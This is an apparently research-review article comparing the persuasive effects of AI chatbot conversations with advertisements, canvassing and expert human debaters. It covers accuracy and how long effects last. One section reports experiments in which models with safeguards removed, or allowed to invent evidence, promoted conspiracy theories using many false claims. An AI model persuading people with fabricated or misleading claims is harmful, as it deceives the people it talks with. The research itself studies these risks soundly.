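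The comparison favours AI in two other ways. First, the experiment tested very few videos. One that was 50% better than the immigration video would match the average AI conversation, and such a video could exist if policy videos vary as much as candidate advertisements do. Second, the median chatbot wrote 614 words, while a speaker in a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150. But a campaign can't easily make its advertisements four times as long, and people might stop watching if it did, so for a campaign choosing between the two formats, the extra words are one of the advantages of conversation.

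A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models on 6,157 people, with each model arguing against the participant's existing view. Averaged over both issues and both sides, the share of people persuaded was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The intervals overlap widely because each average covers only four combinations of issue and side. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise, and there Claude's lead over Grok was 6 points, clearly larger than chance would explain.

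Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. A comparison with an earlier study by some of the same researchers supports this. That study found Claude 3.5 about as persuasive as campaign videos, whereas the newer models were more persuasive than the immigration video. But the 2025 experiments cannot show whether models improved between August and November, because the participants and arguments differed between the two experiments, as well as the models.

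### The results side by side

The table gives effects in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The outcome column shows whether each effect is a change in an average rating or in a share of people.

| Study and format | Sample | Issue | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues, advertisements | 34,000 Americans | President, 2016 | Insurance advertisement | Rating of candidate, converted to 0–100 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.2) |
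| Coppock and colleagues, advertisements | 34,000 Americans | President, 2016 | Insurance advertisement | Share intending to vote for candidate | 0.7 (−0.7 to 2.1) |
| Hewitt and colleagues, advertisements | 94,000 Americans | Other offices, 2018 | Public service video | Likelihood of voting for candidate, 0–100 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Hewitt and colleagues, advertisements | 102,000 Americans | Other offices, 2020 | Public service video | Likelihood of voting for candidate, 0–100 | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) |
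| Hewitt and colleagues, advertisements | 303,000 Americans | President, 2020 | Public service video | Likelihood of voting for candidate, 0–100 | 0.8 (0.7 to 1.0) |
| Kalla and Broockman, campaign contact | 29 estimates | General elections, last two months | No contact | Vote share | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.6) |
| Kalla and Broockman, campaign contact | 23 estimates | Ballot measures | No contact | Vote share | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.0) |
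| Deep canvassing in Miami | 501 voters | Transgender people | Conversation about recycling | Warmth, 0–100 | about 10 |
| Kalla and Broockman, deep canvassing | 6,869 voters | Immigrants, transgender people | No deep canvassing | Attitudes, converted from d | 1 to 2 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o text | British adults | Policies | No persuasion | Agreement, 0–100 | 6.1 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 text | British adults | Policies | No persuasion | Agreement, 0–100 | 6.9 |
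| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversation | 76,977 British adults | 707 policy issues | No persuasion | Agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversation | Initial opponents only | 707 policy issues | No persuasion | Agreement, 0–100 | 15.2 |
| Lin and colleagues, AI conversation | 2,300 Americans | President, 2024 | – | Candidate preference, 0–100 | 2 to 3 |
| Costello and colleagues, AI conversation | 2,190 Americans | A conspiracy theory they believed | Neutral conversation | Belief, 0–100 | about 16, starting from 80 |
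| Chen, Kalla and Le, AI conversation | 12,988 Americans on two issues | College tuition for immigrants | Unrelated video | Share in favour | 20.3 (18.5 to 22.1) |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, campaign video | Same experiment | College tuition for immigrants | Unrelated video | Share in favour | 13.5 (11.0 to 16.0) |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, AI conversation | Same experiment | Minimum wage | Unrelated video or blank page | Share opposed | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.0) |
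| Chen, Kalla and Le, campaign video | Earlier sample, reweighted | Minimum wage | Earlier control group | Share opposed | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, AI conversation | 6,157 Americans, opponents only | Both issues, both sides | Unrelated video | Share persuaded | 11.8 to 18.7, by model |

### Why the effects differ so much

The size of the effect seems to depend most on how settled people's opinions are. The effects of advertising and canvassing were close to zero for presidential candidates, larger for lesser-known candidates and larger again for ballot measures. AI conversations followed a similar pattern, moving attitudes by 2 to 3 points on American presidential candidates and about 9 points on British policies. Less settled opinions may also explain the larger effects in Canada and Poland, though voters and survey panels there could differ in other ways.

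Even among less familiar policies, the effect of AI conversations depends on the issue and on which side the models argue. With the same models and the same kind of participant, conversations moved 20 percentage points of people on college tuition and 14 on the minimum wage. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, models persuaded 17 to 26 percentage points of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the two liberal policies, and 8 to 12 when arguing against them. The models may argue better for liberal positions, or the conservatives who join online survey panels may be easier to persuade. With only two issues, the difference could also be due to the particular topics.

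Some of the spread comes from how the outcome was measured. If a 10-point rise in the average rating again adds about 13 points to the share of supporters, the 20.3-point effect on immigration is equivalent to 15 or 16 points on the 0–100 scale. The 13.6-point effect on the minimum wage is equivalent to about 10 points, close to the British average of 9.4.

Longer conversations probably persuade more, but these experiments don't establish by how much. The conversations ranged from three rounds to a typical seven exchanges, and studies that differed in length also differed in topic. To measure the effect of length, researchers would need to assign it at random rather than compare people who stopped early with people who continued, because those who enjoyed the conversation or found it convincing may have stayed longer.

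The choice of comparison group affects the estimate less, as long as the study has one. Gallegos and colleagues tested AI texts without a control group, and the texts seemed to move people by 9.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the GPT-4o text in the British experiments. Part of that difference may be drift between ratings, which a control group would have measured.

A study that counts only opponents, who have the most room to move, will usually report a larger effect than one that counts everybody. In the British data, opponents moved by 15.2 points and the average across all participants was 9.4. If half the participants were opponents, the other half must have moved by only 3.6 points. The figure for opponents is therefore more relevant to a campaign that can identify them in advance, while a campaign that talks to whoever turns up should expect an effect closer to the average.

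## AI against human persuaders, and what explains the difference

A language model can shift opinions by several points and still do no better than a person would, so comparing the two requires measuring the model's effect relative to a person's. The experiments available by early 2025 suggested that they were about equally persuasive.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined those experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They searched for studies up to May 2025 and found seven, with 12 direct comparisons of models with human communicators. On average, AI led by g = 0.02 (interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is less than a point if the standard deviation is again 30. But the results varied a lot. The sample sizes and the reported I² of 76% imply a prediction interval from about −0.21 to 0.25, so the next comparison could fall anywhere from a 6-point lead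 for humans to an 8-point lead for AI.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether this variation could be explained by the model family, the topic, or whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. None of these made a significant difference on its own, but together they seemed to explain 82% of the variance between comparisons.

That figure is almost meaningless. The three features differ only between studies, so the analysis effectively has seven cases rather than 12. Each study also has a unique combination of model family, topic and format. With six coefficients, the analysis can reproduce nearly any set of seven study averages, whatever caused them. By a rough calculation, if true effects differed between studies purely at random and all 12 comparisons were equally precise, the same analysis would still appear to explain about three-quarters of the variance.

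Some of the coefficients are also hard to believe. When the analysis includes the other features, the disadvantage of single messages rises from 0.05 to 0.49, or 15 points, and GPT-3 appears more persuasive than GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting, in which an analysis with too many coefficients fits noise. Their average is more informative, but it covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the comparisons tested single messages.

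### A quiz with money at stake

Human persuaders in experiments often have little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) paid theirs for succeeding. (An early version of this study is one of the seven in the meta-analysis.) Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, such as whether Plato or Zenon was Socrates' most famous student, and earned money for correct answers. On each question, a persuader tried to steer them by text chat towards an answer the researchers had assigned, which could be right or wrong. The persuader was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the quiz takers did not know which.

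People chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human, a lead of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). Many would have chosen the right answer anyway, so the more revealing comparison is with people who took the quiz alone:

| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
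|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When we convert Claude's lead to r, the result again depends heavily on which standard deviation we divide by. Liu and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the quiz, which gives a standard deviation of about 20 points and r = 0.19. Using single answers instead gives a standard deviation of about 48 points and r = 0.08.

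A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. This evidence is weaker because Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from their earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

Claude's lead also fell during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and dropping by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. A single conversation may therefore overstate the advantage of an AI that people talk to repeatedly and sometimes catch being wrong.

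### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with expert persuaders rather than paid ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the best persuaders they could find and let them prepare. Between October 2025 and May 2026, these people and six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried to persuade British participants on the same ten policy positions.

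Some of the persuaders were ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Others had qualified by finishing in roughly the top tenth of a tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 persuasive conversations. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten positions. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

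Ordinary workers could win £10, while every other group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus of roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to AI. The table gives effects and leads in points.

| Persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead | Lead as r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
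| 132 ordinary workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 0.14 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 0.09 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 0.10 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 0.08 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | £30 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | 0.07 |

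The last column assumes a standard deviation of 30 points. If it were 25, AI's lead would be r = 0.16 over ordinary workers and r = 0.09 over elite debaters.

These values are close to the median of r = 0.10 that O'Keefe and Hoeken found for choices between two versions of a message. Replacing a champion debater with a leading AI model makes about as much difference as a typical change of wording did in older studies. The same lead sounds much bigger as a percentage. AI moved people by about 12.9 points and the debaters by 8.3, so AI was over 50% more persuasive.

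AI's lead over human persuaders is also much more consistent than the advantage of one kind of message over another. AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, whereas with the median prediction interval, the favored kind of message would do worse than the alternative about one time in five. But ten issues in one country are a limited sample, and the spread in the meta-analysis shows that results can change a lot with the design and the model.

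In the policy experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the researchers pulled the individual estimates towards the group average to reduce noise, which also makes outstanding individuals harder to detect. But even without this adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

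The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, within the margin of error (−0.5 to 2.5).

Some features of the experiment favoured AI. Participants could only communicate by text, which is natural for a chatbot but unusual for debaters and canvassers. To keep out AI-written messages, the researchers disabled pasting, so debaters had to retype anything they had prepared, and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The models' instructions also used the strategy that had been most persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion*, after tests on tens of thousands of people. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants,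 so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

The advantage did extend to raising money for charity, but most of it had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again months later.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first round of conversations, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI with slower, shorter replies. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and instructed it to keep them short, adjusting the instruction daily until the average length was close to the debaters'.

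The restrictions reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), leaving it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers randomly assigned participants to the normal or the restricted AI, so the restrictions must have caused the drop.

However, the experiment changed length and speed together. Even with the same messages, a long wait could make a conversation tedious or give people time to think of objections. Two further groups, one with short, fast replies and one with long, slow ones, would show which restriction made the AI less persuasive.

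The restricted AI also wrote somewhat more than the coached debaters. Its conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for theirs. Multiplying turns by words per message gives about 350 words per conversation for the restricted AI, 280 for the debaters and 1,900 for the normal AI.

Message length might also help explain the tie in the meta-analysis. Many of those comparisons were between one AI text and one human text, which gave the AI less room to write more than the human. But this is a guess, because the models were also older, which could explain the tie too.

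### The number of claims

Longer replies contain more information, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this is why AI wins. They used a language model to count the factual claims in each conversation that someone could check. The normal AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 conditions, covering the AI models and groups of human persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average effect very well, with R² = 0.89. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line on another accounts for, and the researchers used the logarithm of the number of claims.)

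This strong correlation does not prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. Each of the 13 points is an average over hundreds of conversations, which hides the variation between individual people. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, and the AI conditions with the most claims had longer, faster and more polished messages. Other measures that rise with message length, such as the number of commas, would probably predict persuasion well too.

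Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar fit among humans alone, also with R² = 0.89, so the line doesn't merely separate AI from humans. But this analysis included only four human groups, and with four points, even a correlation that strong falls just short of statistical significance. The groups with more claims also had more skill, practice and incentive to succeed.

The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters is a problem for the theory that persuasion depends only on the number of claims. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made about 12. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The drop from 12 to fewer than five is nearly as large proportionally, so on that theory the debaters should have been 3 or 4 points less persuasive than the restricted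 AI. They may have made up the difference by choosing better claims, or people may have responded to something else in their messages.

Randomly assigning prompts gives better evidence. In *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave models one of eight instructions, and the instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across the instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Instructions can change a message's tone or structure as well as its number of claims.

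At 0.30 points per claim, the restricted AI should have lost about 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. The smaller loss would make sense if later claims add less than earlier ones, as the older research on adding evidence also suggests.

Newer models may produce more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on a subset of the same issues, reports 2.0 claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.7 in *Levers*. But the older figure averages over many models and instructions, so the two are not directly comparable.

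In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of the AI's persuasiveness one at a time. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that each person believed. In some versions, the researchers announced the AI's persuasive aim, presented the conversation as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect, nor did replacing the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts, evidence or reasoning.

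This is good evidence that the content of the argument matters, at least for beliefs about facts, but weaker evidence about how much the quantity of content matters. The version without facts also lacked reasoning, so it was a much bigger change than cutting a few claims. The version with shorter replies had only 137 people, and Costello and colleagues had planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect. They could easily have missed a loss of a quarter. The restricted AI in the debating experiments lost only about 30% of its effect, even with messages less than a fifth of the usual length.

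AI may also persuade better than humans because it sounds more confident. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "definitely" than human persuaders did, and that these words partly accounted for its lead in the quiz. In the policy conversations, AI used fewer of them than humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may well sway people who don't know the answer to a quiz question, but it doesn't seem to explain AI's advantage on policy.

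A direct test would keep replies at 300 words and randomly vary the number of claims. For now, the evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the R² of 0.89 suggests. The amount an AI can write in a short time accounts for most or all of its lead over expert humans, and facts and reasons are probably the most important part of what it writes.

### Strategies, training and personalization

*Levers* tested eight instructions, including telling stories, appealing to what similar people think, matching arguments to a person's moral values, and deep canvassing. The instruction to provide information worked best, although many theories of persuasion predict that something other than facts should. Compared with the basic instruction to "be as persuasive as you can", it did 2.3 points better and the runner-up did 1.4 points better, while moral matching and deep canvassing did worse.

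Each strategy had only one written instruction, so a better storytelling prompt might have been more persuasive. Deep canvassing failed even though canvassers have used it successfully on doorsteps. Perhaps being listened to means more when the listener is a person, or perhaps the questions leave less time for arguments. In 71% of the human conversations in the policy experiments, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-led ones.

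Further training can make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added 0.3 points, which was within the margin of error. Having a second model choose each reply, as described earlier, added 2.3 points. The same selection method added 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

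The number of claims also explains little of the selection method's effect. The method added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3-point effect, leaving about 2 points unexplained. The second model must have been selecting for something else, such as the relevance of the claims or the way the reply presented them.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave models each person's initial rating and reasons for it, and in some experiments also details such as age, education and party. A model without this information can still adapt to what the person says, so the result measures the benefit of knowing more in advance, not the whole benefit of adapting to the person.

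Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggested a much larger benefit from personal information. According to Hölbling and colleagues, each of the experiment's comparisons between AI and humans had 300 participants. With that many participants, the margin of error is about ±7 points on the scale used here, which is far too wide to measure a benefit of half a point.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues tested both personalization and conversation in two experiments with 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 tried to change each person's view on immigration or on teachers discussing politics in school. People received a general message, a message tailored to their background and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help them find their own reasons for changing their minds.

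The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order, because tailoring should make arguments more relevant and conversation should make people think harder about them. But the general message, the tailored message and the argument worked about equally well. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The interview, in which the AI offered no arguments of its own, was often the weakest and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes.

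Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. Their result can still be compatible with *Levers*, where conversation beat a static message by 2.9 points, which made it about one and a half times as persuasive. If the same ratio held for a message that moves people by 3 points, conversation would add only 1.5 points, which is the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect. Their results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit from conversation, but not with the large one that theories of deeper thinking might suggest.

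### True and false claims

A persuader who relies on facts may be tempted to invent some. In *Levers*, 81% of the AI's claims were more accurate than not, but about 30% were inaccurate for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

This doesn't mean that the false claims made the models more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their data, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number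 of claims.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared truth and falsehood more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checks. The table shows how many points people moved towards the AI's side on a 0–100 scale.

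| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
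| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When models could lie, the true side had no consistent advantage on average, but arguments against the theories produced large changes of mind more often. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

The figures are changes from before to after, without a control group. Costello and colleagues did not include a control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no drift. Any drift in one direction would inflate one column and shrink the other, which could bias the comparison between the two sides, though probably not by much.

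The instruction to stay accurate cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds but barely affected arguments against them. Part of the reduction came because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model should have promoted a theory, it didn't try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Even when it did try, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. A false theory has fewer true facts in its favour, so a model limited to the truth has less evidence to use.

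Some persuasion remained, because carefully selected true statements can mislead people. For example, someone who hears from a model about a real government cover-up may assume there was another. Fact-checking individual claims would not catch this.

Listeners seem to be poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the policy conversations with debaters and AI, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to whether people felt the persuader had lied. Quiz takers learned to resist Claude's wrong answers, but they had ten questions in which to notice a pattern and already knew some of the answers.

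The accuracy of AI persuasion therefore depends heavily on the companies that build the models and the people who instruct them. In the last conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, as the other models were, but it mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

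## How long persuasion lasts

Almost every effect described so far comes from answers people gave within minutes of reading a message or finishing a conversation. A voter may hear an argument weeks before an election, so a campaign also needs to know how much of the effect will remain when people vote.

To find out, researchers contact the same people again and repeat the questions without repeating the persuasion. They recontact the control group as well, because events in the meantime can change everyone's opinions. The difference between the groups at that point is the later effect, and

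retention = later effect / immediate effect

If the conversation in the invented experiment moved people by 9 points at first, and the groups still differ by 3.6 points a month later, retention is 40%.

Some people never answer the second survey, which can distort the measured retention. Suppose half the conversation group moved by 18 points and the other half didn't move at all, for an average of 9, and nobody's opinion changed afterwards. If 80% of the people who moved return but only 40% of the others do, the average among those who return is 12 points. Dividing 12 by the original 9 gives a retention of 133%, when the true figure is 100%. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating both the initial and later effects from only the people who returned. But if the conversation itself causes some people to drop out, the returning conversation and comparison groups are no longer alike,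 and that calculation can also mislead.

Retention is also a ratio of two uncertain numbers. With 500 people per group, the immediate effect had a margin of error of ±1.6 points. Suppose 300 people per group return, and their answers now correlate with their first ratings at 0.8 instead of 0.9. The margin for the later effect is then ±2.9 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the ratio is roughly

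SE(retention) ≈ retention × √((SE of later effect / later effect)² + (SE of immediate effect / immediate effect)²)

In this example, the 95% interval for retention runs from about 7% to 73%. A smaller immediate effect makes this uncertainty worse, because the researcher is dividing by that effect, which could be close to zero.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports effects of this size. In July 2021, the researchers showed Americans articles or a video from MSNBC or Fox News about breaking up large technology companies. They then counted how many of nine companies each person wanted to break up, and compared the results with those of people who had seen something about food instead. The table gives the change in the direction each outlet argued for.

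| Message | Immediately | A week later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | 0.17 | 0.24 | 141% |
| MSNBC video | 0.49 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Fox News video | 0.31 | 0.11 | 37% |
| Fox News articles | 0.21 | about 0 | about 0% |

This doesn't show that MSNBC's articles grew more persuasive with time, because both estimates are imprecise. The immediate effect could have been anywhere from 0.03 to 0.31 companies, and the later effect anywhere from 0.05 to 0.44. The experiments are good evidence that a short article or video can still have an effect after a week, but they don't show clearly how much of the effect remains.

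### Advertisements and opinion articles

In early 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomize when its television advertising started in 18 media markets and how much each market got. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, tracked opinion with a telephone poll while the campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, reports in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, that Perry's standing was 4.7 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran. Their effect on opinion the following week was −0.2 points.

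*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how quickly the effect of advertising fades by matching about 12,000 survey interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the advertising in each person's television market up to the day of the interview. Per viewing, advertisements from that day had about 38 times the effect of those from the previous six weeks. Half the effect disappeared in about four days, but 5–10% seemed to last for six weeks.

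In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, Hill and colleagues found a half-life of only one or two days and no lasting effect. This fits the Texas result well. At that rate, between 1% and 9% of an effect remains after a week, so Perry's 4.7 points would have shrunk to less than half a point.

Hill and colleagues could not assign the advertising at random, so campaigns may have advertised more where opinion was already moving. As a check, they looked at the 7% of people who watched no television news, and the advertisements had no apparent effect on them. The four-day half-life is also uncertain, because the estimate depends on the curve fitted to the data. An exponential curve, which assumes that the same fraction of the effect disappears every day, gave 11 days, while a power curve, which falls steeply and then flattens, gave two.

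The immediate effects were probably larger in the 2006 races, but they faded faster. Testing only immediate effects can therefore lead a campaign to choose the wrong advertisement. For example, an advertisement that moves people 3 points with a half-life of a day and a half will have an effect of about 0.1 points after a week, while one that moves them 1 point with a half-life of four days will still have an effect of 0.3 points.

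The effects of newspaper opinion articles lasted much longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested five articles in two experiments, one with members of the public and one with elites. The articles changed attitudes to the policies they discussed by about half a point on a 7-point scale, or 8 points on a 0–100 scale, and the effects lasted at least a month. According to Baum and colleagues, about half the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest then held steady. If the effect had kept halving every ten days, one point on the 0–100 scale would have remained after a month instead of four.

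The contrast with advertising has several plausible explanations. Someone who reads an article spends minutes on an argument about one policy and may hear nothing more about that policy for weeks, whereas a viewer of a campaign advertisement will probably see the opponent's the same evening.

### Careful thought and the sleeper effect

The elaboration likelihood model offers another explanation. It predicts that attitudes last longer when people form them by thinking carefully about the arguments, because careful thought connects the new opinion to other things they know. An opinion based on a cue, such as the speaker's prestige, should fade as people forget the cue. Hill and colleagues use this idea to explain why most of the effect of advertisements disappears, since most viewers give them little thought, and they attribute the small remaining effect to the few who do think about them.

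The prediction is reasonable, but Hill and colleagues note that few studies have tested it and that some of those have problems. They describe an experiment on urban growth in which Chong and Druckman found that strong arguments had lost most of their effect after 21 days, except among the people who most enjoy effortful thinking. But Baum and colleagues say an earlier study by the same pair found decay among such people. Kumkale and colleagues estimate that a credible source loses almost half its advantage within about two weeks, which does fit the idea that cues wear off quickly.

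Persuasion occasionally seems to grow with time. Hovland's wartime team compared the opinions of soldiers who had and hadn't watched an army propaganda film, and found a larger difference after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a message because they distrust its source, but later remember the arguments without connecting them to the source.

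*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 datasets on such messages, with a first follow-up after 18 days on average. The table shows how agreement changed between the immediate and later measurements, again assuming a standard deviation of 30 points.

| What people received | Change (d) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.23 | −7 |
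| A message alone | −0.11 | −3 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 | +2 |
| No message | +0.08 | +2 |

Agreement with the distrusted messages rose no more than it did among people who had received no message. On average, these messages kept their effect, while trusted ones lost some of theirs. Persuasion grew, by d = 0.25 or about 7 points, only when the reason for distrust came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about it. The typical group that received a distrusted message had 27 members. Baum and colleagues report that recent research has mostly failed to find such growth outside limited circumstances.

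The timing of AI disclosure could matter. The sleeper effect is most likely for someone who learns only after a conversation that the AI had instructions to mislead them. Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning beforehand, so there is less reason to expect it to wear off in this way.

### After a conversation with AI

Researchers have followed up AI conversations after one month, two months, and five to ten months. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale.

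| Study and persuader | Topic | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers*, GPT-4o | British policies | 1 month | 9 to 10 | 3 to 4 | 36% for the first conversation, 42% for the second |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 Turbo | A conspiracy theory people believed | 2 months | about 16, starting from 80 | No measurable decline | about 100% |
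| Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| The same experiments, human persuaders | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The effects of AI conversations on policy views do not seem to last unusually long. After a month, slightly less of the initial effect remained than in Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's study of opinion articles, where about half remained, though the issues and participants differed.

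The conspiracy result stands out for how long it lasted. One possible reason is that people who learn that a supposed fact is false don't need to relearn it, whereas people who change their opinion on tax will keep hearing the other side. Costello and colleagues' participants also began with a belief of their own that they cared about, which may have made them think harder about the evidence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, inviting back everyone from their experiments with debaters and canvassers. In the policy experiments, 2,782 of 4,055 participants answered again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked with a human, and the AI's lead held up after adjusting for possible differences in who returned. The researchers had not registered the follow-up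 in advance, but it repeated the original questions and used the same type of analysis, which left them little room to pick a favorable result.

The AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but that difference could easily be chance. If the humans had also kept about 15%, they would have had 1.1 points left, well within the interval for their later effect. The AI may still have led simply because its initial effect was larger.

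Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that AI's effects fade faster. They had considered this possibility because AI's long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections, and the elaboration likelihood model implies that changes of mind made this way should be fragile.

A remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is more than twice the average presidential advertisement's immediate effect in 2020 (0.8 points). That comparison favors the AI, because opinions on less familiar policies are easier to change. In the charity experiment, however, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations four and a half months later.

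### Fitting a decay curve

If persuasion faded exponentially, researchers could calculate the half-life from a single follow-up:

half-life = time × ln 2 / −ln(retention)

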